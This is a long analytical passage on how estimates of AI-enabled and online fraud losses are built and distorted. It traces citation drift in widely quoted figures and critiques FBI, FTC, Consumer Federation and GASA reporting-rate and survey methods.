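ScamVerify, which sells a scam-checking service, kept Deloitte's $40 billion but changed the place, the starting year, the definition and the source. It says AI-enabled fraud cost $12.5 billion worldwide in 2025 and will cost $40 billion in 2027, "according to Juniper Research and Experian analysis".

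The $12.5 billion may come from a January 2026 *Fortune* headline, which *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites in a footnote. According to the headline, consumers had lost $12.5 billion to fraud the year before, and Experian, the credit bureau, was warning that AI scams would explode. A hurried reader could easily assume that the $12.5 billion was lost to AI scams.

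ScamVerify then fills in the earlier years, with about $4 billion for 2023 and $8 billion for 2024. It also suggests that the true 2025 figure could exceed $40 billion because most victims never report, but this applies a multiplier to a sum that nobody had reported as AI fraud. The meaning of another figure changes within the page. The text says AI-written messages grew from 4% to 56% of phishing attacks, while a table gives 56% as the share of attacks that succeed.

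### The Hong Kong video call

Individual cases need the same checks. In January 2024 an employee of a Hong Kong company joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters money as instructed. A Deloitte article gives the loss as US$25 million. An article by Jagtiani and colleagues on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's website gives it as nearly 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or US$3.2 million. Both cite the same CNN story, which has "$25 million" in its headline.

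The Hong Kong dollar trades at about 7.8 to the US dollar, and 25 ÷ 7.8 = 3.2. The $3.2 million figure is almost certainly the result of a writer mistaking CNN's US dollars for Hong Kong dollars and converting them again. AI CERTs and ScamVerify both give a more precise loss of $25.6 million, which converts to almost exactly HK$200 million. Police or a company would be likely to announce a round sum like that, which points to US$25.6 million as the correct figure.

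Fraud losses have a heavy tail, so an error this size in one entry could distort the total for a list of deepfake frauds. The two articles also give different dates. Jagtiani and colleagues put the fraud in February, which is when CNN published its story. Someone merging lists of cases could enter a $25 million theft in January and a $3.2 million theft in February, and so count one crime twice.

Jagtiani and colleagues also cite an industry survey as evidence that AI-enabled fraud is rising. It found that 79% of financial institutions had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2024. As they describe it, the survey covered payments fraud in general, so it can't show how much of that fraud involved AI or whether the share was growing.

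### Eight million deepfakes

In early 2026 the British government announced a framework for testing deepfake detectors. Its announcement, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, includes an estimate that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) repeated the estimate and attributed it to "government figures".

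The figure of eight million deepfakes is at least a year older than the announcement. It appears in the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a case study that Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* covered in February 2025. The case study mentions "a projected eight million" in passing, with no source or method. In a later case study, the UK government wrote that around eight million deepfakes "were shared". The projection had come to be presented as an estimate and then as a fact without the number changing, which is a warning sign because a real count would be unlikely to match the projection so closely.

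Other publications that repeat the figure do not reveal its origin. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) credits the estimate to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm. DeepStrike now says it was only repeating the British government, and that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet. Poland Insight's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and Hate Speech* cites the figure from a European Parliament report of July 2025. A reader who saw all of these might think that a government, a parliament and a security company had each confirmed the number, when they may all have been repeating one unsourced sentence.

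A more likely origin for the 500,000 is an estimate from DeepMedia, a company that was developing deepfake detection tools. *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023), a Reuters report from May 2023, quoted the company's forecast that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes would appear on social media worldwide that year. If the government started from this estimate, both figures in the comparison are forecasts. They may also cover different things, because DeepMedia left out still pictures and the government's definition of a deepfake includes them.

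How 500,000 became 8 million can only be guessed, but the growth rate may come from a 2020 study by Sensity, another detection company. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the European Union's police agency, cites the study, which found 85,047 deepfake videos online and a total that doubled every six months. At that rate the total doubles four times in two years, and 500,000 doubled four times is exactly 8 million. If so, somebody applied a growth rate from 2020 to a forecast from 2023. The same rate applied to Sensity's own count gives 5.4 million by the end of 2023, about eleven times DeepMedia's number. Either the doubling had stopped or the two companies were counting different things, and the rate wouldn't justify the 8 million in either case.

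Articles that repeat the figure add errors of their own. A sixteenfold rise in two years is fourfold a year, or annual growth of 300%. The *Fortune* article puts annual growth at "nearing 900%", which would turn 500,000 into about 50 million in two years. Colman's *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* gets the two-year percentage right but describes a passing remark in the case study as "a recent UK government study". Colman runs a detection company, Reality Defender, and adds that the number looks small beside his firm's own observations. Parameter reports eight million deepfake "incidents" in Britain alone, "nearly quadruple" the 2023 level. The writer seems to have used the one-year growth factor for two years, and has attributed what was probably a worldwide total to a single country.

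### Ninety per cent synthetic

The third claim, that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026, is usually attributed to Europol. Its report states that experts estimate "as much as 90 %" may be synthetic by then. Although that sentence refers to "experts", it cites only a 2020 book by Nina Schick, an author and speaker on generative AI. Her speaker profile, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives the book's prediction as over 90% by 2030. The profile is weaker evidence than the book, which may contain more than one prediction, but the four-year discrepancy is reason enough not to quote the date.

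Schick also advises Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and Truepic, which sells ways to authenticate media, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. Both companies would benefit if people believed the prediction. In Fortune (2025), Synthesia's chief executive recalled making a bolder prediction five years earlier, that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025, and conceded that it is "hard to measure where we are exactly". The two predictions date from about the same time and may share a source, though nothing in either account proves it.

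Later versions dropped the qualifications. Harrison, in *Experts*, quotes Europol's sentence accurately, but under a headline that changes "may be" to "Will Be". IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* presents the 90% as Europol's own warning, next to the 8 million, in a story about fraud. In the same paragraph as the 90%, Europol explained that people make most synthetic media for gaming or to improve services or the quality of life, so even a correct 90% would be almost no use for estimating crime.

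The prediction also didn't specify what it was a percentage of. Suppose a website has ten articles by journalists, each with 10,000 readers, and 90 machine-written pages that nobody opens. Its content is 90% synthetic if you count pages, but 0% if you count what people read. Counting by file size, or counting only material posted in the past year, would give other answers. The year in the prediction is almost over, and nobody can say whether the prediction came true.

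## Correcting complaint data for victims who do not report

Nobody seems to have counted the eight million deepfakes. Complaints are better evidence, because behind each one is a person who filled in a form, and an outsider can check the agency's total against its own tables. But most victims never fill in the form. An estimator who wants to include them has to scale the reports up:

estimated total = reported total ÷ reporting rate

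The multiplier is one divided by the reporting rate, so if victims report one dollar in ten of their losses to the agency, the multiplier is 10. Small errors matter more when the rate is low. A rate of 5% gives a multiplier of 20 and a rate of 2% gives 50, but researchers can hardly distinguish those rates with a survey that finds 200 victims.

### The FBI's first AI count

The FBI began labelling complaints for AI in 2025. Its complaint center received 22,364 that year with the label "AI Related", and the people who filed them reported losing $893 million. That is 2% of the center's complaints and 4% of the money. The FBI breaks the figures down by type of crime, and these are some of the main entries:

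| Type of crime | AI complaints | AI losses | Share of all reported losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses, at an average of about $145,000 per complaint. Distress calls cost victims a little over $5 million, although they are probably the best-known AI scam.

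The label requires only "a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count leaves out victims who never suspected AI and can include fake "AI trading bots". Investment swindlers have the most reason to advertise AI, so many of the labelled complaints could involve fake bots. If every labelled investment complaint were about a bot with no AI in it, reported losses under the label would fall to $261 million. The FBI has not published a breakdown.

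The FBI worries more about victims who don't notice that AI was used. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the comparison can't show it, because the gap would be the same if the offenders in the remaining cases had used no AI.

The figures in the tables also don't add up to the headline totals. The complaints listed by type of crime add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 short, and the losses add up to $799 million, which is $95 million short. The FBI gives no reason. Double counting can't be the cause, since it would make the sums too high and the FBI assigns each complaint only one type.

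The types also add up to less than the total in the FBI's tables for all internet crime, at 768,452 complaints out of 1,008,597. The most likely explanation is that many complaints have no listed type, and that the FBI includes them in its headline totals but not in the breakdowns. This would also explain why the FBI's cryptocurrency pages count 8,712 complaints that also mention AI, while its AI pages count only 7,623 that also mention cryptocurrency, though these should be the same complaints. The difference in losses is $83 million, close to the missing $95 million. One detail doesn't fit this explanation, because under the FBI's definitions the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a type. Until the FBI explains the gap, it is safer to quote $893 million as the total and to treat the figures for each type as minimums.

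### The Federal Trade Commission's correction

The FBI doesn't adjust its figures for people who stay silent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, does so in its yearly report to Congress on fraud against older people. It works from Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools reports to the FTC with those from other federal agencies, the states and the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that take complaints about companies. For 2023 the FTC calculated the total like this:

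1. Split the reported losses by size. People who lost less than $1,000 reported $108.1 million between them, and people who lost $1,000 or more reported $10.2 billion.
2. Assume that 2.0% of the smaller losses reach the database. Dividing by 0.02 gives $5.4 billion.
3. Assume that 6.7% of the larger losses do. Dividing by 0.067 gives about $153 billion.
4. Add the two, for a total of $158.3 billion.

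The evidence behind the two rates includes no fraud with an average loss of $10,000 or more, so nobody knows how often people report losses that large. The FTC then repeated the calculation with the extreme assumption that they always do. That leaves the $9.7 billion reported in this group unadjusted and lowers the total to $23.7 billion.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), published that December, applies the same rates to the reports for 2024. The two versions differ in only one row:

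| Size of loss | Reported | Total if victims report 6.7% of the largest losses | Total if victims report all of the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| All losses | $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

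Reported losses have a heavy tail. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they accounted for 93% of the money lost. The FTC has some evidence about the smaller frauds but none about the large ones that make up nearly all of the total.

The FTC estimated that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024. For 2025 the range was $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*. (Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the lower end as $13.3 billion.) The upper end rose by 47%, while the losses that older people reported to the FTC rose by only 25%, from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. If the FTC kept its method, the extra growth probably came from complaints to the FBI. The FTC's estimates for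 2024 included some FBI complaints that its reported totals left out, and the losses that people over 60 reported to the FBI rose by 59% in 2025.

### Nine enforcement cases

The rates of 2.0% and 6.7% come from one study by an FTC economist, *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018). It covers nine consumer protection cases for which the FTC held the company's customer records. The records show how many people each company cheated, and Consumer Sentinel shows how many complaints there were about that company. Dividing complaints by victims gives a reporting rate that doesn't depend on what victims remember or admit.

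| Case | Victims | Complaints per 100 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | 12.3 million | 0.035 | $40–$90 |
| Ideal, payday loan applications | 2.0 million | 0.07 | $30–$40 |
| SimplePure, dietary supplements | 681,124 | 0.095 | $90 |
| WinFixer, computer security scans | 304,493 | 0.35 | $60 |
| Platinum, payday loan applications | 69,576 | 0.73 | $110 |
| PHLG, money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | 10.9 | $500 |
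| AdvStrategy, business opportunity | 11,361 | 2.8 | $2,200 |
| Guidance, business coaching | 6,696 | 2.9 | $1,600–$8,000 |
| MoneyNow, business opportunity | 1,801 | 14.4 | $2,800 |

The FTC uses a reporting rate of 2.0% for losses under $1,000, the plain average of six cases, and 6.7% for larger losses, the plain average of three. A single case dominates each average. Without PHLG, the rate for small losses drops to about 0.26%, and the 2024 estimate for them rises from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion. Without MoneyNow, the rate for larger losses drops to 2.9%, and the estimate rises from $188 billion to about $441 billion. Without either case, the total is around $500 billion.

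The headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) includes estimates of that size, putting record reported losses of $15.9 billion next to estimates "upwards of $500 billion". If both figures cover the same victims, only about 3% of the money lost was reported. Two of Raval's three larger cases had similar rates, so $500 billion isn't absurd. But the method offers little support for that figure, because its answer more than doubles when one fraud with 1,801 victims is left out of the average.

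The two smallest cases may be unusual, because Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, to have enough for statistical analysis. MoneyNow could therefore qualify only if at least 8.3% of its victims complained. A fraud of the same size with a 3% complaint rate would have produced about 54 complaints and been excluded. The cutoff suited Raval's purpose of comparing the people who complain with the people who get cheated, but it also raises the average complaint rate and so lowers the FTC's estimate of the total.

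Keith Anderson (not the Ross Anderson of the cybercrime studies) used the FTC's consumer surveys to examine how many victims complain. Of the people who had experienced fraud, 4.8% said they had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body, and 2.6% said they had complained to government. The FTC cites these results as background but doesn't use them in the calculation. The results also mostly concern small frauds. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three quarters of victims had lost $250 or less.

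People who lose $200,000 may behave differently. A large loss gives a victim more reason to call the authorities, but also more to be ashamed of. The Fortune article includes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. The FTC's high estimate implies that about $14 of such losses go unreported for every dollar reported, while its low estimate implies that all of them are reported. Neither is likely, and there is no evidence for choosing a point in between. Raval's method could provide some if investigators seized the customer list of a fake trading platform and checked how many of the people on it had complained.

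Reporting rates also differ between communities. Raval found that the ratio of complaints to victims is 61% lower in an area where all residents are Black than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in the same comparison for Hispanic residents. The pattern appeared in frauds that cost tens of dollars and in those that cost thousands. Raval took this as evidence against the idea that victims in these areas simply don't know where to complain, and thought lower social trust was a better explanation. By Raval's estimate, a complaint from a majority-Black area should count about twice as much as one from a typical area. A single national multiplier will underestimate fraud in areas with low reporting rates, even if the national total is right.

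### The same correction applied to AI complaints

Dividing the $893 million by 6.7% gives about $13 billion. But the average AI complaint involves about $40,000, so most of the money is probably in losses of $10,000 or more. If victims reported nearly all of those, the total would stay near $0.9 billion. Neither figure is the true cost of AI fraud.

The multiplier corrects only for victims who didn't complain, not for those who complained without mentioning AI or who mentioned AI that wasn't there. So the $13 billion, if the rate were right, would estimate the losses of everyone who mentioned AI in a complaint or would have done so had they filed one. Most of those losses could still come from fake trading bots. A later section covers how to estimate the share of victims who don't notice AI.

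The rate probably isn't right for this purpose. It comes from two business opportunity schemes and a coaching scheme that predate the current wave of AI fraud, and it measures complaints to every agency that feeds Consumer Sentinel. The FBI's center is only one agency, so its rate should be lower, which would make the multiplier larger. People who realise that a machine fooled them may also be more or less willing to report than other victims, but nobody has measured the difference.

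The two figures can't serve as the lower and upper limits of a range. AI fraud could total less than $0.9 billion if enough of the labelled complaints involve no AI, or more than $13 billion if most victims never notice that AI was used. The $893 million is only the amount that people who mentioned AI told the FBI they had lost in 2025.

### The $119 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, used a simpler version of the method. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in the United States at $119 billion for 2024. It divides the FBI's total for that year by the share of fraud victims who told the police, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics, a government agency, found in a 2017 survey of 51,200 adults:

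$16.6 billion ÷ 0.14 = $119 billion

The figure is easy to trace and the arithmetic is correct, but the calculation treats the 14% of victims who report as if they had lost 14% of the money. Suppose 90 of 100 victims lose $500 each and one in ten of them reports it, while the other ten lose $50,000 each and half of them report it. Then 14 of the 100 victims report, matching the survey rate, but they account for $254,500 of the $545,000 lost, or 47%. Dividing the reported losses by 14% would give a total of $1.8 million, more than three times the actual loss.

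The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this, and correctly replies that no reliable national figure exists for the share of dollars that victims report. That is a reason to publish a wide range, but the Federation calls its $119 billion estimate a floor. The FTC's low estimate for the same year is $31.3 billion. Although it covers a somewhat different set of frauds, it shows how far the total can fall if large losses are reported at a higher rate.

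The report's own sources allow an even lower figure than $119 billion. In one of them, a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, 26% of the adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. This survey is newer than the 2017 one, and its 26% is closer to what the FBI counts because it covers only online crime and only people who lost money. Using 26% gives $64 billion. The reporting rates in the report's main table run from 2.6% to 43%, which would give totals from about $640 billion down to $39 billion.

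Unlike the survey results in that table, the "FTC Loss Analysis" row is not independent evidence. The Consumer Federation of America calculated its reporting rate of about 7% by dividing the $9 billion reported in 2022 by the FTC's estimate of $137.4 billion. But the FTC reached that estimate by assuming that people report 2.0% or 6.7% of their losses, so the division only recovers the assumption.

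Some of the other errors run in the opposite direction. Telling the local police isn't the same as filing a complaint with the FBI's center, so the share of victims who do the latter should be below 14%, and the multiplier should be higher. The multiplier may be too high for companies, however. The survey covered only individual adults, but the $16.6 billion includes $2.8 billion from business email compromise, which the report scales up to $19.7 billion. A company that has just wired $2 million to a fraudster is probably more likely to report it than an individual victim, because it has lawyers, insurers and a bank advising it.

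The report also applies the 14% reporting rate to every state, which turns California's $2.5 billion into $18.1 billion. Using the same rate everywhere adds no information about which states lose most. It also assumes that people in every state are equally likely to report, which is hard to reconcile with Raval's results.

An estimate made by dividing reported losses by a fixed reporting rate rises whenever reported losses do. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) set $150 billion beside the FBI's $20.9 billion for 2025. Dividing $20.9 billion by 14% gives $149 billion, so the headline figure looks like the previous year's calculation repeated with new data. Comparing the two estimates suggests that online fraud grew by 26%, but that is only the growth in reported losses, because the 14% still dates from 2017. The FTC's upper estimate of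 $119.5 billion for 2025 is almost the same as the previous year's estimate, but the two don't confirm each other, because the FTC's covers only people over 60, in a different year, and uses a different method.

### When the form changes

The multiplier method can measure trends only if the reporting rate stays constant, and an agency can change that rate without meaning to alter its statistics. On 22 October 2020 the FTC replaced its online complaint form. The old form took seven steps and told people near the start that the FTC couldn't resolve individual complaints. The new one took two steps and asked people to "report to help fight fraud".

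Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared daily complaints for 60 days before and after the change. They used a regression discontinuity, fitting a trend line to each side of the date and measuring the jump between them. Fraud was unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden jump would probably come from the form. Completed online complaints rose by 28%. The number of visitors to the site did not rise, but a larger share of them completed a complaint. Complaints made by telephone or to other bodies, which the new form didn't affect, did not change significantly.

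Someone who looked only at the monthly totals would have reported a wave of fraud in November 2020. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2023), put the jump at 40%.

The new form changed the mix of complaints as well as the number. Complaints about telemarketing and impostor scams increased the most. Many people get these calls and few lose money, so the main reason to report is to warn others, and people are more willing to do that when it takes less time. Voice cloning should also turn up first in these frauds, so an analyst who didn't know about the form could have mistaken the increase for an early sign of AI.

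Easier reporting can't explain much of the rise in older people's reported losses, from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. The number of loss reports rose by 59% over the same period, and the change to the form may account for a good part of that. Complaints from people who gave an age of 60 or over jumped by about 40% when the form changed, partly because more people filled in their age. But reports of losses over $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125 in those four years, and they made up 68% of the money in 2024.

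The FTC's estimates still use reporting rates from before the change. If reporting to the whole network had risen by 28%, the 6.7% rate would now be 8.6%, and the FTC's estimate for losses of $1,000 or more in 2024 would drop from $188 billion to $147 billion. The true effect is smaller, because the FTC's website supplies only part of the database.

The FBI's data also has breaks. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Older people were already receiving plenty of fraudulent emails in 2023, so the eightfold rise in 2024 probably reflects changes in how the FBI recorded complaints or ages more than changes in what criminals did.

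The count of AI complaints is more exposed to this than any of these series, because it depends on what people happen to write. After the FTC's change, people's typed descriptions were 36% shorter. If the FBI shortened its form in the same way, fewer people might mention AI, and the count could fall while AI fraud grew. Adding a question about AI would raise the count. If 5% of complainants ticked yes, it would more than double to about 50,000. News coverage could also raise the count, since a victim who has just read about cloned voices is more likely to suspect one.

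The FBI's tables for people over 60 have an asterisk for AI in 2023 and 2024 because the label didn't exist then, so no trend can be measured until the 2026 figures are published. Before interpreting that trend, an analyst should find out whether the form or the labelling rules changed, and compare the AI count with complaints that neither change would affect. If AI complaints double in a year when investment fraud as a whole grows by 10%, either offenders have switched to AI or victims have started to mention AI, and an analyst can't tell which from the complaints alone.

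## Asking the public through surveys

A victimisation survey doesn't depend on anyone's decision to complain. Researchers ask a sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, whether or not they told the police, and then scale up the answers:

estimated total = (adults in the population ÷ people surveyed) × sum of the losses they describe

To estimate the number of incidents, the researchers add up incidents instead of losses.

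### The Crime Survey for England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has run since 1981. Interviewers ask people aged 16 and over, face to face, about crimes in the previous 12 months (the survey's reference period). They start with screening questions in everyday words, because someone who paid a fake online shop may not think of it as fraud. Anyone who answers yes then describes the incident in detail, and staff use the description to decide which offence it was, if any, before it is counted.

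The Office for National Statistics estimated from the survey that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. In the same period people reported 348,944 frauds directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every 13 estimated from the survey. This ratio is only a rough guide to the reporting rate, since the service also takes reports from people the survey leaves out.

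Reports to the service rose by 15%, partly because the police replaced the old reporting system in December 2025. Reports from UK Finance, the banking industry's association, rose by 79%, mainly because its members participated more actively. Neither the new system nor the members' greater participation affects the survey.

The headline figure for the year to June 2026 includes crimes from as early as July 2024, because the interviews ran from July 2025 to June 2026 and each covered the previous 12 months. Many of the frauds also cost the victim nothing in the end. Of the 4.2 million in the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics estimated that about 3 million involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. That leaves roughly 900,000 frauds with a lasting loss.

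The survey excludes businesses, tourists, children under 16, and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. An identical survey in Hong Kong would have missed the deepfake video call, because the victim was a company. Embarrassment is another gap. The survey's questions on domestic abuse are ones that people answer privately, since victims may not tell an interviewer, but interviewers ask the fraud questions aloud. Someone ashamed of having sent money to an invented lover may well say nothing. (Asking people about their acquaintances, which a later section covers, is one way around this.)

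### What one answer can do

Surveys can estimate the number of victims more easily than the money lost, because a few people suffer most of the losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that a sample that represents the population therefore does not represent the losses. In a survey of 1,000 people that stands for 200 million adults, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

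That respondent may be telling the truth, or he may have typed two zeros too many or counted profits that a fake trading site promised him. Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft, found evidence that a handful of answers dominated most surveys of this kind, with as few as one or two supplying more than half of the estimate. In their slides, they compared accepting such answers unchecked to writing software that trusts whatever a user types in, a mistake programmers learn early to avoid.

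These mistakes don't cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500, while anyone can overstate a loss by any amount.

The table applies researchers' three usual remedies to the 1,000 victims from the first section, of whom 990 lost $500 each, nine lost $20,000 each and one, a company, lost $5 million.

| Remedy | Estimated total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.7 million | One false answer could ruin the estimate |
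| Trimming: drop the largest 2% of answers | $0.5 million | Discards true losses along with false ones |
| Median: multiply the middle answer by the number of victims | $0.5 million | Describes a typical victim and ignores the large losses |
| Follow-up: call back everyone with a large claim | $5.7 million if the claims hold up | Takes time, and some people refuse |

Trimming and medians limit the effect of false answers, but they make the estimated total too low, at about a tenth of the true figure in this example. The median is still the right figure for telling the public what a victim usually loses. For a total, it is better to follow up with people who claim large losses, which takes less work than it sounds because there are few of them. An interviewer might need to call five people out of 1,000 and ask when the money left, how they sent it and whether a bank statement shows it. If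 some refuse to answer, the researchers can publish the total with and without their claimed losses.

Managers of complaint data do something similar. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre says in *continued action critical to combat fraud* that it removes duplicates and unreliable reports of high losses before publishing its totals.

Surveys measure small, common losses well, but they usually miss the largest frauds, even when every respondent answers honestly. Figures for those rare, large losses have to come from banks, courts and police.

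### False yeses

Some respondents who have never been victims will say they have. They misread the question, click at random, or count a scam email they deleted. The share of a sample that answers yes is

share who say yes = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

where *v* is the true share of victims, *a* is the share of victims who admit it, and *f* is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes. Suppose all victims answer truthfully and 1% of the others don't:

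| True share of victims | Share who say yes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | about elevenfold |

If 1% of people are victims and just 1% of the rest wrongly answer yes, a survey will record about as many false yeses as there are real victims. A larger sample doesn't fix this, and victims who answer no only partly offset it. Even if half of all victims answered no, the survey would put the share of victims at about 1.5%.

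In the classic case, the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz estimated from a survey that Americans use a gun to defend themselves against a criminal 2.5 million times a year. Newspapers and the Congressional Research Service repeated the figure as established fact, and opponents of gun control used it. In *The gun debate's new mythical number*, Cook, Ludwig and Hemenway (1997) compared it with their best estimate of 1.3 million gun crimes a year. It is hard to see how defensive uses could outnumber gun crimes by almost two to one, although the number of gun crimes isn't a strict ceiling of the kind Singer used, since people can draw a gun on an unarmed burglar.

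The 2.5 million was about 1.3% of American adults at the time, so false answers from roughly one person in 75 could have produced all of it. Hemenway had drawn this argument from epidemiology, where doctors who screen for a rare disease face the same problem, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *gun threats and self defense gun use*. Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that he had no credible evidence that their respondents had answered falsely. They had a point, because the formula shows what a small error rate would do, not that the error occurred. The comparison with gun crimes makes the error likely.

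AI-enabled fraud is rare enough for surveys to run into the same problem. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. Even if the real number of victims were 100 times higher, they would be under 1% of American adults. A pollster who asked 1,000 adults would then expect to find about eight real victims, and if 1% of the others wrongly said they were victims, about ten false ones.

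Some survey respondents report real losses that happened before the period in question. A frightening or expensive event tends to feel recent, so a woman who lost her savings 15 months ago may place the loss within the last 12. If a fifth of the previous year's victims do this, the estimate rises by 20%. Forgetting lowers the estimate, but people mostly forget small losses, so total losses can be overstated even when the number of victims is about right. To reduce misdating, interviewers can ask for the month and tie it to a birthday or holiday. They can also interview the same people twice and discard incidents already reported in the first interview. A shorter reference period helps memory, but a three-month period catches only about a quarter as many victims as a full year, which roughly doubles the margin of error relative to the estimate.

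### People who sign up for surveys

Face-to-face interviews are expensive, so many scam surveys use opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards. Researchers can set quotas and weights so that the panel matches the country by age, sex and region, but this doesn't correct for two other problems. Panel members spend more time online than most people, so scammers have more chances to reach them, and some members rush through the questions to collect the reward.

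The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together governments, police, banks and technology companies, runs the largest surveys of this type. For GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand* (2025), a research agency questioned 1,000 members of an online panel, and 23% said they had lost money to scams in the previous 12 months.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many people ticked yes for any scam attempt they had seen, whether or not it met the questionnaire's definition. The questionnaire defined a blackmail scam as one in which the respondent had paid money, or handed over personal or financial information, because of a threat. Of the 725 people whom scammers had contacted, 24% said this had happened to them in the past year. Scaled up, that is about 700,000 blackmail victims in a country of four million adults. Of the same 725 people, 30% said they had been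 deceived by a firm that promised to recover money from an earlier scam. That is about 217 people, nearly as many as the 225 who had lost money to any scam.

Official surveys give much lower numbers. Netsafe's *New Crime Statistics Back Up Need For Multi-agency Coordinated Response To Scams* reports that New Zealand's official crime survey found that just over one adult in ten had experienced fraud or cybercrime in a year, whether or not they lost money. Netsafe, an online safety charity, also partnered with GASA on the 23% figure.

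The gap is as wide in Britain. GASA's 2025 survey put total losses at £9.4 billion and the average at £878.60, according to Credit Connect's *£9.4bn lost to scammers in the past year* (2025). Dividing the total by the average gives 10.7 million victims. For roughly the same year, the Crime Survey found about 3 million frauds with a loss in England and Wales, where nine in ten British people live. That figure includes fraud using stolen card details as well as scams.

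Online surveys can use sampled panels instead of volunteers. For Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 4,682 adults from a panel that it recruits by sampling addresses. Of these, 17% had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, including people who later got it back. Consumer Reports gives a margin of error of 1.91 percentage points, while the formula from the first section gives at most 1.43 for a sample that size. The reported margin is larger because the survey is weighted, so some answers count more than others. This makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,600.

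### From $1.03 trillion to $442 billion

GASA's worldwide totals are probably the most quoted figures from any scam survey. Its *International Scam Losses Over US $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put losses at $1.03 trillion, based on 58,329 respondents. A year later the total was $442 billion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, a scathing article on a telecoms risk site, asked why nobody was celebrating. It accused GASA of not explaining the drop and pointed out that Feedzai, GASA's partner in both reports, sells fraud prevention.

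GASA described the changes on a page of method notes at the back of its New Zealand report. For 2025, a new research agency set quotas on age, sex and region and weighted the results. It removed at least the top 2% of reported losses, and the top 5% in some countries. The new total also covers only the 42 markets in the survey, whereas earlier reports extrapolated to the world's population. The notes don't show how much of the $588 billion difference came from each change, so nobody outside GASA can tell whether scam losses rose or fell.

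Roya News' *Financial Fraud Costs the Global Economy Billions in 2025* (2026) reports that INTERPOL's 2026 fraud assessment put the cost of financial fraud to the global economy at over $442 billion in 2025. That figure is almost certainly GASA's, which covers only 42 markets. GASA's New Zealand interviews ended on 14 March 2025, and if those in other countries kept to a similar timetable, most of the losses date from 2024.

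In 2026 GASA changed its method again, and explained why in *Measuring What Matters*. Respondents now say whether they encountered a scam, pick it from a detailed list, say whether they interacted with the scammer, and then say whether they lost money. They choose a range for the loss and later type the exact amount. Anyone reporting a loss in the upper half of the range must confirm it at both steps. GASA discards answers that contradict each other, and losses larger than the household's yearly income unless the respondent mentions taking on debt or gives a convincing explanation.

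The share of adults who had lost money fell from 23% in GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) to 9% in GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026). The effect on New Zealand's total appears in News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026), an AI-written article whose arithmetic checks out:

| New Zealand | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
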